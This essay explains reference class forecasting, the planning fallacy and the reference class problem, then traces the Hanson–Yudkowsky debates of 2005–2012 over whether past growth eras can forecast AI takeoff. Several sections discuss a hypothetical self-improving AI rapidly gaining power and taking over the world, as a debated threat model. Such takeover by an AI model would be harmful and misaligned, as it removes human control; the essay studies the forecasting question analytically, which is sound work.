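# Reference class tennis in debates about AI risk

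## Outside views and the problem of choosing a reference class

In arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous, one side cites the many technologies that frightened people but proved manageable, and the other cites what happened to less capable species when a more capable one arrived. Both cite real history, but neither has a way to show the other which precedents are relevant.

Critics call this kind of exchange reference class tennis. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new case and uses to predict its outcome. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 30 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate of early closure is 30 percent, and a banker might use that as a first guess at the next restaurant's chance of closing within a year.

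The advice to start from base rates draws heavily on psychological research on how people plan. That research is fairly solid, and people on several sides of the AI dispute appeal to its authority, so it matters what the psychologists showed and under what conditions.

### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes the *inside view* predicts from the details and causes of the case itself, such as the steps of the plan, the people involved and the likely snags. Someone who takes the *outside view* sets those details aside and predicts from the record of similar past cases. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A worker who can do a fifth of a project each day expects, on the inside view, to finish in five days. But if the worker has finished every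 earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, then on the outside view, the worker should expect to take thirty days.

The best-known example comes from Kahneman's own career. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. After about a year, when the team had made some progress, he asked everyone present to write down how many months the team would need to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a team member who was an expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had tried to write a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had taken from the same stage.

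The expert, visibly uncomfortable, replied that about 40 percent of those teams had eventually given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether their own team had any advantage over the others. The expert said no, and that he thought it was slightly below average in resources and potential. Nobody disputed the figures or proposed scrapping the project. The team dropped the subject and finished some eight years later.

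Kahneman and Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a leading party to the disputes over AI risk, reprinted the passage in his 2007 post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.) Kahneman and Lovallo concluded more generally that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. People who take the inside view anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. The "timid choices" of the title arise for a related reason. People who look at each gamble in isolation are too cautious because they fail to see how the risks would even out over many gambles.

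The anecdote is weak evidence, because it covers one project and the "statistics" were one man's memory of other teams. It is still striking, because the expert had the relevant knowledge all along. Kahneman had asked everyone for an estimate, so the expert had presumably written down a figure between 18 and 30 months himself, a few minutes before he recalled that no team he knew of had finished in under seven years.

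### What the planning studies found

Better evidence came from students. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies of what Kahneman and Tversky had named the planning fallacy: the confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, held by someone who knows that most similar projects have run late. In the first study they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average the students predicted that they would submit in 33.9 days, and they took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. The researchers had also asked for a date on the assumption that everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average answer to that was 48.6 days, still a week short. (These averages leave out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping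 records, so if anything they flatter the forecasts.)

The second study covered ordinary tasks that students meant to complete within the week. Academic tasks took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and tasks such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment took 9.2 against 5.0. The students said they were about 74 percent certain of meeting their academic forecasts, but they met 37 percent of them.

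Two later results from the same psychologists are widely cited in discussions of the outside view. *Inside/Outside View* reports that Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had completed similar work in the past, they said, on average, one day before the deadline. In a study of Christmas shopping, students who first visualised how, where and when they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a comparison group that did not do this expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so visualising the task made the forecasts less accurate and did not lead students to finish earlier.

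Studies by Buehler and colleagues suggest why people ignore a record they know well. In the third study, students thought aloud as they made a prediction. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task and how it would go, and about 7 percent concerned their own past experience, most of it past success. They tended to attribute earlier failures to temporary outside circumstances specific to the occasion, so those failures seemed irrelevant to the new forecast. In the fourth study, the researchers instructed some participants to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction, and the optimistic bias disappeared in that group.

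Two findings in the studies count against simply ranking the outside view above the inside view. The thesis students badly underestimated how long they would take, but their predictions correlated strongly with their actual times (r = 0.77), so their inside knowledge helped them predict which theses would take longer. In the fifth study, observers predicting how long other people would take made more use of past experience but overestimated the times, so forecasters who consult the record can also be wrong, in the opposite direction.

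Still, the practical advice seems right for tasks like these, and Yudkowsky, later a prominent critic of outside views about AI, gave it bluntly. In *Planning Fallacy* (2007), he told readers to ask how long similar projects had taken "without considering any of the special properties of this project", and to accept the answer however long it sounded. He limited this advice to projects broadly similar to a class of earlier ones.

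The reliability of an outside view depends mostly on how closely the new case resembles the past ones. Consider a student who has written dozens of essays with the same habits and similar deadlines. The essays differ in topic, length and the circumstances in which they were written, but the next essay differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from one another. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, meaning that someone could shuffle them, the new one included, without losing any information relevant to the forecast. When there are many such cases, a person who insists that this time is special will usually be wrong, since the earlier occasions all looked special too.

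Project managers have turned the idea into a procedure. In the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy*, the planner assembles a sample of similar projects, works out the distribution of their costs or durations, and compares the new project with that distribution. The later steps depend on finding similar cases, which was not always easy even in the student research. Buehler and colleagues counted "the elusive definition of 'similar' experiences" among the obstacles to learning from the past, because past cases can seem too different from each other to compare meaningfully.

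### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the outcome that interests us may be common in one class and rare in another. Hans Reichenbach had to face the problem directly because he took probability to be a matter of how often something happens in a long series of cases, which makes every probability relative to some class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that defining probability in another way, for instance as a reasonable degree of belief, usually doesn't avoid the problem, and that other leading interpretations of probability face versions of it.

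Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a precise statement. Let F be the outcome of interest, and suppose that an individual belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂. The problem arises when neither class contains the other and

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂),

that is, when F is more frequent in one class than in the other. The requirement that neither contain the other is there for a reason. If S₂ were simply a part of S₁, a forecaster could prefer S₂ as the more specific description. With two classes that merely overlap, that way out is closed.

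Life insurance makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that an insurer wants to know the chance that a woman called Alice will die within the next twelve months. She is 47, she smokes, and she works as a roofer. The insurer's records for people it has covered in the past look like this (the figures are invented):

| Class | People | Deaths in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–49 | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
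| Smokers | 50,000 | 750 | 1.5% |
| Roofers | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% |
| Smokers aged 45–49 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Roofers who smoke | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Roofers aged 45–49 | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Roofers aged 45–49 who smoke | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Alice belongs to all seven classes. On a policy that pays out £100,000, the expected cost of insuring her for the year is £300 if the insurer goes by her age group and £1,500 if it goes by her smoking.

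None of these rates is wrong. With more records, the insurer could measure each one more precisely, but they would still differ, and nothing in the table shows which one is right for Alice. Waiting to see what happens also helps little, because her surviving the year would be consistent with both a 0.3 percent risk and a 1.5 percent risk.

Some knowledge of what kills people can make the choice less arbitrary. The rate for smokers is high partly because many smokers are old, and Alice is not, so the insurer ought to take her age into account. This is a good argument, but it uses the inside view to choose a class for the outside view. Roth and Tolbert allow that a forecaster can defend a choice of class with a theory of the mechanism at work, but they add that the theory also needs testing against data and that two theories may do equally well.

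### The narrowest class with good statistics

The usual remedy, associated with Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps somewhat in Alice's case. If the insurer narrows the class from all smokers to smokers aged 45 to 49, it excludes elderly smokers and still has data on 9,000 people. The range of estimates also shrinks, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent across the three broad classes to 0.5 to 1.0 percent across the three classes that combine two of Alice's traits.

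Narrowing the class one step further does not work, however. The class that matches Alice in all three respects has 40 people in it, none of whom died, but that is too few people to show that a 47-year-old roofer who smokes runs no risk of death. If the true yearly risk in that class were 0.5 percent, the chance that all 40 would survive the year would be 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82 percent. If the risk were three times as high, the chance would still be about 55 percent, so a year without deaths would be unsurprising either way. Adding more of Alice's traits, such as her weight, her medical history and the town she lives in, makes the class smaller still, and as Roth and Tolbert point out, the class of people identical to her in every way is empty. The rule does not specify how much similarity to give up for a larger sample, so the forecaster has to judge that, as well as whether the statistics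 are "reliable".

Sometimes a case belongs to two reference classes that give different probabilities, and nobody has figures for the cases that belong to both. Reichenbach held that this problem has no formal solution and that the forecaster should draw no conclusion until someone has gathered more information about the overlap.

A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert take from the philosophical literature shows how much information about the overlap between reference classes can matter. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Ten of those present were former Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if we class him with the whole crowd, 0.1 if with the scouts and 0.33 if with the Canadians. The puzzle is meant to show that the evidence supports several answers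 at once, but the counts, taken literally, imply that Alfred paid, which makes all three base rates irrelevant. Nine paying scouts and 2 paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so someone who paid must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does.

An insurer also makes the same kind of forecast for thousands of people, and Roth and Tolbert argue that this largely removes the practical difficulty. Suppose two statistical models fit the records equally well but disagree about many customers. The analyst can take the customers on whom the models disagree, split them into two groups by which model gives the higher risk, and compare the predictions with the deaths in each group. If a group is large and the models' average predictions for it are far apart, they cannot both match the record, so the analyst can reject or correct at least one. The analyst can thus use each group as a new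 reference class for testing the models. Roth and Tolbert do not claim that this helps with a single forecast about one individual, where two people can hold incompatible but equally well-supported estimates and have no group of cases on which to compare them.

### The claims about AI

Disputes about AI risk are mostly about a single forecast of this kind, or a few linked ones. *Superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. *Catastrophe* usually means the deaths of a large part of humanity, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone can accept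 one of these forecasts and reject another, for example by expecting superintelligence but a slow takeoff, or a fast takeoff without catastrophe.

A first superintelligence would by definition have no predecessors, so the class that matches it most closely is empty. Anyone who wants a base rate must use a wider class, such as new technologies, failed predictions of doom, newly arrived species, or past accelerations in economic growth. Some of these classes have only a handful of members, and in most of them the members differ greatly from one another. The dispute is usually over whether AI belongs in any of them.

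## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2005–2008, on growth eras and the origin of life

On 12 October 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the extropy-chat mailing list about whether anyone could take an outside view of AI. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both had read Kahneman and Lovallo's paper with the story of the curriculum team, but they drew opposite lessons from it.

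Yudkowsky held that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source. He argued that nothing in the past resembled the arrival of AI that closely, so there was no outside view of when it would come. Hanson replied that the paper contained no such requirement. He proposed a reference class of all events that someone had predicted while claiming that nothing else was similar to them. He said that counting how often these events happened, and how long they took, would give a useful estimate even to someone who knew nothing else about AI.

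Yudkowsky rejected this in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He answered that the outside view worked for the curriculum team because the team had obvious predecessors. If someone has to invent the class after formulating the question, he argued, the answer they hope for will affect which cases they think are relevant, and even which class occurs to them. He asked why the class should not be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of predictions of unprecedented events, so whoever drew one up would probably remember the examples that suited their thesis.

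He refused to say what makes a class obvious, arguing that a list of criteria would only give people more ways to fool themselves. That may be true, but his refusal left opponents with no way to test whether a class was obvious.

Hanson (2005) replied, under the same title, that the feeling of facing a unique problem was the bias Kahneman and Lovallo had warned about. He granted that people can bias an analysis by leaving out cases that go against their conclusion. But he argued that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically ...", much as simple linear models often beat experts' intuition.

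The comparison with linear models helps him less than it seems to, because those models do well where researchers have many past cases with known outcomes. Hanson's reference class might have supplied such cases, but neither man counted them. Yudkowsky's rule is also weak, because it exempts the strangest predictions from any comparison with the past, and most people who have predicted something unheard-of presumably thought they deserved the exemption.

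### Growth eras

By 2008 Hanson was using a different reference class, sudden accelerations in growth, which made another upheaval look almost due. A count of predicted wonders that never arrived would presumably make AI look unlikely. He made the growth argument in *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on 20 June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which Yudkowsky also contributed, and in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for engineers that appeared in IEEE Spectrum the same month.

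Hanson argues in the article that a modern economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one of them hardly changes the total. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he could see no effect of computers or any other single technology in the figures. Over a longer period, though, the growth rate has jumped a few times. Hanson called these jumps "singularities". The long stretches between them are growth eras, in which the economy or its forerunner doubled at a roughly steady rate.

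For the farming era, Hanson used estimates of world product by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, which show output doubling about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000. For the hunting era, he used population, which grew from some 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million humans over roughly 2 million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings, each taking about a quarter of a million years. He was more tentative about an earlier era of brain growth. His older paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

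| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | Human population | about 250,000 years | roughly 140 times | about 9 |
| Farming | World economy | about 900 years | about 250 times | about 7 |
| Industry | World economy | about 15 years | about 60 times | about 10 so far |

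The extrapolation takes one division. If the next era speeds growth up as much as farming or industry did, its doubling time is today's doubling time divided by a number between 60 and 250:

15 years ÷ 60 = 0.25 years, or three months

15 years ÷ 250 = 0.06 years, or about three weeks

Hanson's post and article, however, both give "a week to a month".

### How much choice one class leaves

The likely explanation is in the older paper, where Hanson fitted two models to the same two million years of estimates. In the simpler one, world product is the sum of separate economies, each growing at its own steady rate. Fitting the estimates takes four of these economies. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to nothing in particular and seems to be there only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

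The other model combines an old economy x and a new one y by the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. The number a sets how abruptly the new economy takes over. With a = 1 the formula is an ordinary sum. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. For the coming of farming the best fit was 2.4. For industry it was 0.094, which implies that the industrial revolution was still only half finished when Hanson wrote. On this model industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world was doubling every 15 only because it was still in the middle of the change.

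Dividing 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, so Hanson wrote of a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". He may also have divided 6.3 years by the rounder figures of 60 and 250, which gives 38 days and 9 days, close to the range of a week to a month, but he doesn't show that calculation.

| Version | Doubling time today | Past speed-ups | Next doubling time |
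|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures of the 2008 article | 15 years | 60 to 250 | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Sum of four economies | 15 years | about 4 to 270 | about 3 weeks to 4 years |
| CES combination | 6.3 years | about 140 to 250 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The longest estimate is about 160 times the shortest, although one author made them all after choosing the reference class and nearly all the data.

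Hanson preferred the CES model, which produced the figure of two weeks. It has the same number of adjustable parameters as the four-part sum and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 1.8. But it did worse when he used only the data up to 1900 to predict how much world product would grow over the following century. World product actually grew by a factor of 37. The sum predicted 35 and the CES model predicted 22, mainly because the CES model placed the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost the same with the shorter record (6.4 years against 6.3), so Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of timing.

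The dates vary as much as the speeds. If the industrial era includes as much growth as the hunting or farming era did, the CES model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. If it includes as much as the era of brain growth, the date is 2072. Other ways of counting give dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson took the dates that had already passed as a sign that a transition was overdue, but they could equally be evidence against the assumption that eras include similar amounts of growth.

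His wording also changed between versions. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days, while the blog post *Flexible Law Wins* gives the figure as "every few weeks or less".

Other writers have doubted that there were distinct eras. *Hyperbolic growth*, which also uses DeLong's estimates, lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The doubling then under way had already lasted more than 20. On this reading, growth accelerated more or less continuously until the later twentieth century, when the acceleration stalled. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a model of continuous acceleration that, taken literally, implies the economy will reach infinite size this century. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay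 on the blog Cold Takes, compares the two views. It finds no very strong reason why growth eras should follow a pattern, but calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

The data are too poor to settle this. The paper relies on two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC, one of 10,000 people at about two million BC and one of half a million at 750,000 BC. A modeller who joined the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* conceded that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than verbal argument. Every version of Hanson's calculation supports the fairly modest conclusion that, if another transition of this kind comes, growth afterwards will be at least several times faster, and possibly hundreds of times faster.

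### Who gains from a new era

Hanson's second forecast, about inequality, mattered more to the argument about AI risk, because faster growth is not in itself a danger. Yudkowsky feared that a single AI, perhaps in somebody's basement, might improve itself enough within weeks to take over the world. Hanson answered in *Outside View of Singularity* that the advantage of going first seemed to have shrunk with each transition. Britain began the industrial revolution, for example, but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. His outside view therefore suggested only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

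He offered three reasons for the trend. Later eras had fewer generations per doubling, so a first mover had less time to pull ahead. Information spread more easily, so others could copy an innovation before its owners displaced them. And as groups came to depend on one another over larger areas, a small group found it harder to displace its neighbours. The argument depends heavily on these claims about causes. A forecaster who relies on them is using the inside view to decide what the record means, as the insurer does when setting aside the death rate of elderly smokers.

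Hanson ended the post by predicting that people would find excuses to treat the next transition as an exception, as they had with the dotcom economy.

### Plato's candle

Yudkowsky, who later admitted that this last remark had annoyed him, replied the next day with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato's *Phaedo* argues that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life must come from death as death comes from life, so our souls survive in Hades. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Plato defends this argument with modern psychology. He insists that death belongs with sleep in the class of cyclical processes, and that anyone who points out differences between them is pleading a special case, like a software manager who explains why his project will be on time.

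Plato's opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why death should not be compared with a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not relight itself the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life resembles sleep, but Phaecrinon does not, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Phaecrinon argues more broadly that the psychologists had generalised across cases almost as alike as tosses of one coin. Christmas shopping changes little from year to year, but nobody would use it to predict how long a textbook will take to write. The inside view succeeded when engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon for the first time by calculating from the behaviour of its parts.

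Plato has two good replies. He says we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have often worked before, so we rely on the outside view to decide when to use the inside view. He adds that once people may argue over reference classes, the software manager will do so too, and will choose the class of projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon answers that people who argue about causes at least have a common subject and may find something to test, whereas two people with rival "self-evident" classes cannot take the argument any further. (In 2010 Yudkowsky named this predicament "reference class tennis".) Yudkowsky gives Plato the last word. Plato suggests that two people arguing about causes may only be agreeing on folly, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

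As a reply to Hanson the parable is unfair, since nobody had studied the cycle of souls, whereas economists had studied growth for decades. Hanson protested that he had never claimed that outside views always win, only that people neglect them. But the candle is a good way of making the problem visible, and a comment under the post, apparently by a reader named Peter de Blanc, put it in mathematical terms. Let H be a hypothesis, I the background information and D the particular facts of the case. Bayes' theorem gives

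P(H | D, I) ∝ P(H | I) × P(D | H, I).

Someone who takes a pure outside view uses the first factor on the right and ignores the other. The result then depends on which facts he puts under I and which under D, so he can get many different answers from the same total evidence by moving facts between them. "Death is part of a cycle" and "death is a burning-out" are two ways of sorting the facts.

### Changing the thing that does the inventing

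Over the following days, Yudkowsky explained why he thought AI in particular did not belong with farming and industry. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted on 22 June, gives the general principle. According to MinibearRex's (2012) summary, two things that look alike need not work alike, and reasoning from one to the other succeeds only when they are especially similar at a deep level.

Yudkowsky made the specific argument a day later. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it with the rest of their exchange ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively). Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which did almost nothing to change natural selection. Human brains produced science and industry, but people still have the same brains as the first farmers. In each case, the process that does the designing stays nearly constant while its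 products accumulate. Occasionally the process itself changes, as it did when sex arose in evolution and science in human thought, and everything afterwards goes faster. An AI that could redesign itself would continually change the process, so Yudkowsky saw no reason why trends from before that point should continue beyond it.

Yudkowsky was particularly bothered that Hanson gave the same estimate whatever the next big innovation might be. If it were a series of drugs, each adding five points of IQ, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would then double every seven years. But if it were an AI rewriting its own code at the speed of transistors, a doubling time of a month seemed far too slow to him. Hanson replied, fairly, that his estimate was unconditional. He didn't know which innovation would come next, and he had never claimed that they would all have the same effect.

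Hanson also tried to test the theory that changes to the designing process matter most. If it were right, the arrival of human culture should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did, but in his figures the three accelerations are similar in size. He also doubted that writing had brought about farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve crops. The test was a good idea because it gave the two men a common set of facts. It could not settle their disagreement, however, because Hanson was measuring population and resource use, while Yudkowsky thought they should measure how good a process is at finding improbable designs.

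Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument at greater length in November 2008. Yudkowsky sorted problems into three kinds. When people understand every part precisely, as with a Moon rocket, they can calculate the outcome. When a problem closely resembles many earlier ones and planners tend to be optimistic, they should use the outside view. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, the best they can do is use what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side.

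Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power doubling every couple of years. The human engineers who produced that trend all thought at the speed of human neurons. Yudkowsky argued that progress ought to speed up if better minds running a million times faster replaced them, but he would not say by how much. He then asked how surprised Hanson would be if Hanson's series of growth eras failed to continue.

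Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. This is a large concession, and it makes the growth eras look more like a starting point for a forecast than a competing forecast. In a post the same day, he listed as common ground that long-term trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". He said their biggest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at under 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

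### The first replicator

Yudkowsky had a historical precedent of his own, the origin of life. He wrote in *The First World Takeover* that for billions of years after the Big Bang, the universe contained only things that formed easily or lasted a long time. A star that burned brightly did not pass its qualities on to other stars. Then a molecule appeared that could copy itself.

Yudkowsky imagined a replicator with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming by accident. If it made 10¹⁰ copies of itself in a tidal pool, an observer picking objects at random would be ten billion times likelier to come across one. The copying errors mattered more than the copying itself, because some faulty copies were better at replicating and made more copies, and some of those were better still. This was the first process in the universe that searched for good designs and built on what it found. All living things on Earth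 descend from that beginning. Extrapolating from stars and rocks would not have led anyone to expect an animal as complex as a squirrel.

Hanson accepted nearly all of this. He thought that life had probably begun before the Earth existed, and he declined to argue about emphasis. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the implications. Yudkowsky denied that he was extrapolating from the replicator. In a later comment he wrote that he inferred from the dawn of life only how large an event self-improving AI might be, and that AI was otherwise as new as replication had once been.

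The origin of life shows that complete breaks with the past can happen, but it is less convincing as support for the weak inside view. Yudkowsky admitted that a watching spirit, and perhaps he himself in its place, might have expected the new molecule to reach the edge of the tidal pool and stop, in which case the inside view would have failed too. The example also has the fault he had complained of in 2005, because he looked for it after deciding that AI would be a break with history, and he chose the largest break there was.

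### Engelbart, and the hammer

Hanson took his counterexample from computing. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart published a plan to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He led a skilled group for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world, given that it had the most powerful invention of the century, an unusually tight loop of self-improvement and a lead of many years. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

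Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He cared about how far the output of a process feeds back into the process itself. Engelbart's tools helped the people who used them but left their brains unchanged, and a later post in the series is titled *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. The case shows that a loop of self-improvement can fizzle out, but Yudkowsky's theory allows for that. He expected such a loop to stay flat below some threshold and explode above it, so the case would show only that Engelbart was below the threshold, not where the threshold lies.

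By this time both men could see that they were arguing about how to classify things, and on 19 November Hanson tried to address that question directly in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He rejected the contrast between deep causes and surface resemblances. A hammer's colour and texture are superficial if you want to know how hard it is to carry, but essential if you want to hang it on a wall as decoration. Every comparison keeps some details and drops others, he argued, and the only issue is which details suit the purpose. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson thought the right abstractions came from the study of innovation and economic growth, and that under those abstractions the arrival of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar.

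Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He argued that to group things under one abstraction is to claim that they will behave alike, so to use the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He asked where Hanson's grouping came from, and whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" was really the line he wanted to draw. One can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have, or from the chemistry of hemlock and muscles, without having seen anyone poisoned. Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's examples with the hammer all relied on somebody having already understood the causes, such as why one should not hold up metal in a thunderstorm.

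Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden acceleration caused by a new channel of feedback, and that economists had many concepts for such things, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. Yudkowsky had devised his own concepts, and they had not been tested in this way.

The argument stalled here. Hanson wanted abstractions with a long record of use, while Yudkowsky wanted abstractions that follow from how the thing being predicted works. Both standards are reasonable, but each favours the man who proposed it. Hanson's has a gap because economists have tested their ideas mostly on industrial-era human economies, and there are only a handful of transitions on which to test a theory of transitions. But Yudkowsky had no tests to offer, and he said himself that his theory yielded only qualitative conclusions.

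Hanson and Yudkowsky made more progress when they discussed causes instead of classification. A few days earlier, Hanson had listed factors that might let one competitor get far ahead of the others, including unequal resources, leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and suggested several more, many of which Hanson added to the list. Phaecrinon had said that people who argue about causes at least have a common subject, and the exchange supports this, although the two men still disagreed widely about how strong each factor was.

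### After 2008

They debated in person in 2011, again without agreement. In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report included in the collected debate, this time drawing on an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in the 1970s. Lucas had criticised forecasters who assumed that past statistical patterns would survive a change of policy, because the change could alter the behaviour that produced them. For example, inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, so a government might infer that it could lower unemployment by raising inflation. But once people came to expect the inflation, they would set wages and prices accordingly, and the pattern would break down.

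Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique against the outside view. He argued that past growth rates were produced by human inventors, whom a self-improving AI would replace. He had made the same argument about Moore's law, but this version was harder for an economist to dismiss as an amateur's private theory. The critique gives a reason to distrust an old pattern once its causes change, but predicting whether the new figure will be higher or lower also requires a model of those causes. Economists could at least check their models against other countries and later years, which nobody could do for a model of an AI that did not yet exist.

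Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, has since changed what the debate is about but has not settled it. In 2008 Hanson named two feasible routes to machine intelligence, writing a mind by hand and copying a human brain into software. He guessed that copied brains would come first and that Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. The systems that now dominate the field were built in neither way. Yudkowsky has counted the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson still discussed AI risk in interviews in 2022 and 2023, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists one from August 2023 under the headline "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". The headline fits his argument in IEEE Spectrum fifteen years earlier that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people.

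Hanson's growth forecast is still unresolved. In the 2008 article, he estimated that the next transition would come around 2075 if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the era of brain growth did. If the transition came on as gradually as the industrial revolution, he wrote, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations.

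## How the dispute got its name, 2010–2012

Yudkowsky made his case against reference class tennis in 2010, but he seems to have coined the phrase a few weeks earlier, in an argument about climate science. Hanson had remarked that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. The LessWrong writer taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, liked the remark but noticed that applying it to climate scientists requires first deciding how to classify them. If they count as "mainstream science", their findings deserve belief. Taw thought the findings were far more likely to be completely wrong if the field counts as "highly politicized science", and almost certainly wrong if it belongs with scientists' predictions of doom, such as Paul Ehrlich's on overpopulation.

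taw's own answer was to use two classes, judging the forecast of the climate by the record of politicised science and the forecast of harm to people by the record of predicted dooms. But *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* also admits that anyone who thought hard enough could find a plausible class leading to any conclusion. taw knew no clear way to choose, except to agree on a class in advance, as planners can when they forecast the cost of a public project. Even the record of failures was open to dispute. A commenter called toto replied that taw was confusing scientists with the media, and asked when the scientific literature had ever agreed that catastrophic overpopulation was certain.

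Yudkowsky commented that it was remarkable how many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis". The exact date of his comment is uncertain, but he probably made it within days of the post of 25 November 2009, which would make it the earliest known use of the phrase. He already had this worry in 2005, when it led him to refuse to say what makes a reference class obvious.

He now guessed that this happens because beliefs come partly from intuition, which people can't inspect. When people try to share a belief, he suggested, they point to the cases that taught them to recognise "that sort" of thing, and someone who learned from other cases isn't persuaded. He proposed looking at how the thing works instead of comparing it with other things.

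A commenter named CronoDAS objected that looking inside often takes too much effort. A bright sixteen-year-old student can't check that a gold atom has 79 protons, and if a well-funded group of cranks insisted on 78, the student could only ask which side was more credible. Yudkowsky answered that the student should work out whose reports of experiments to trust and reason from those. That is sensible, but he concedes a good deal to reference-class reasoning, since people usually judge credibility by the record of similar sources.

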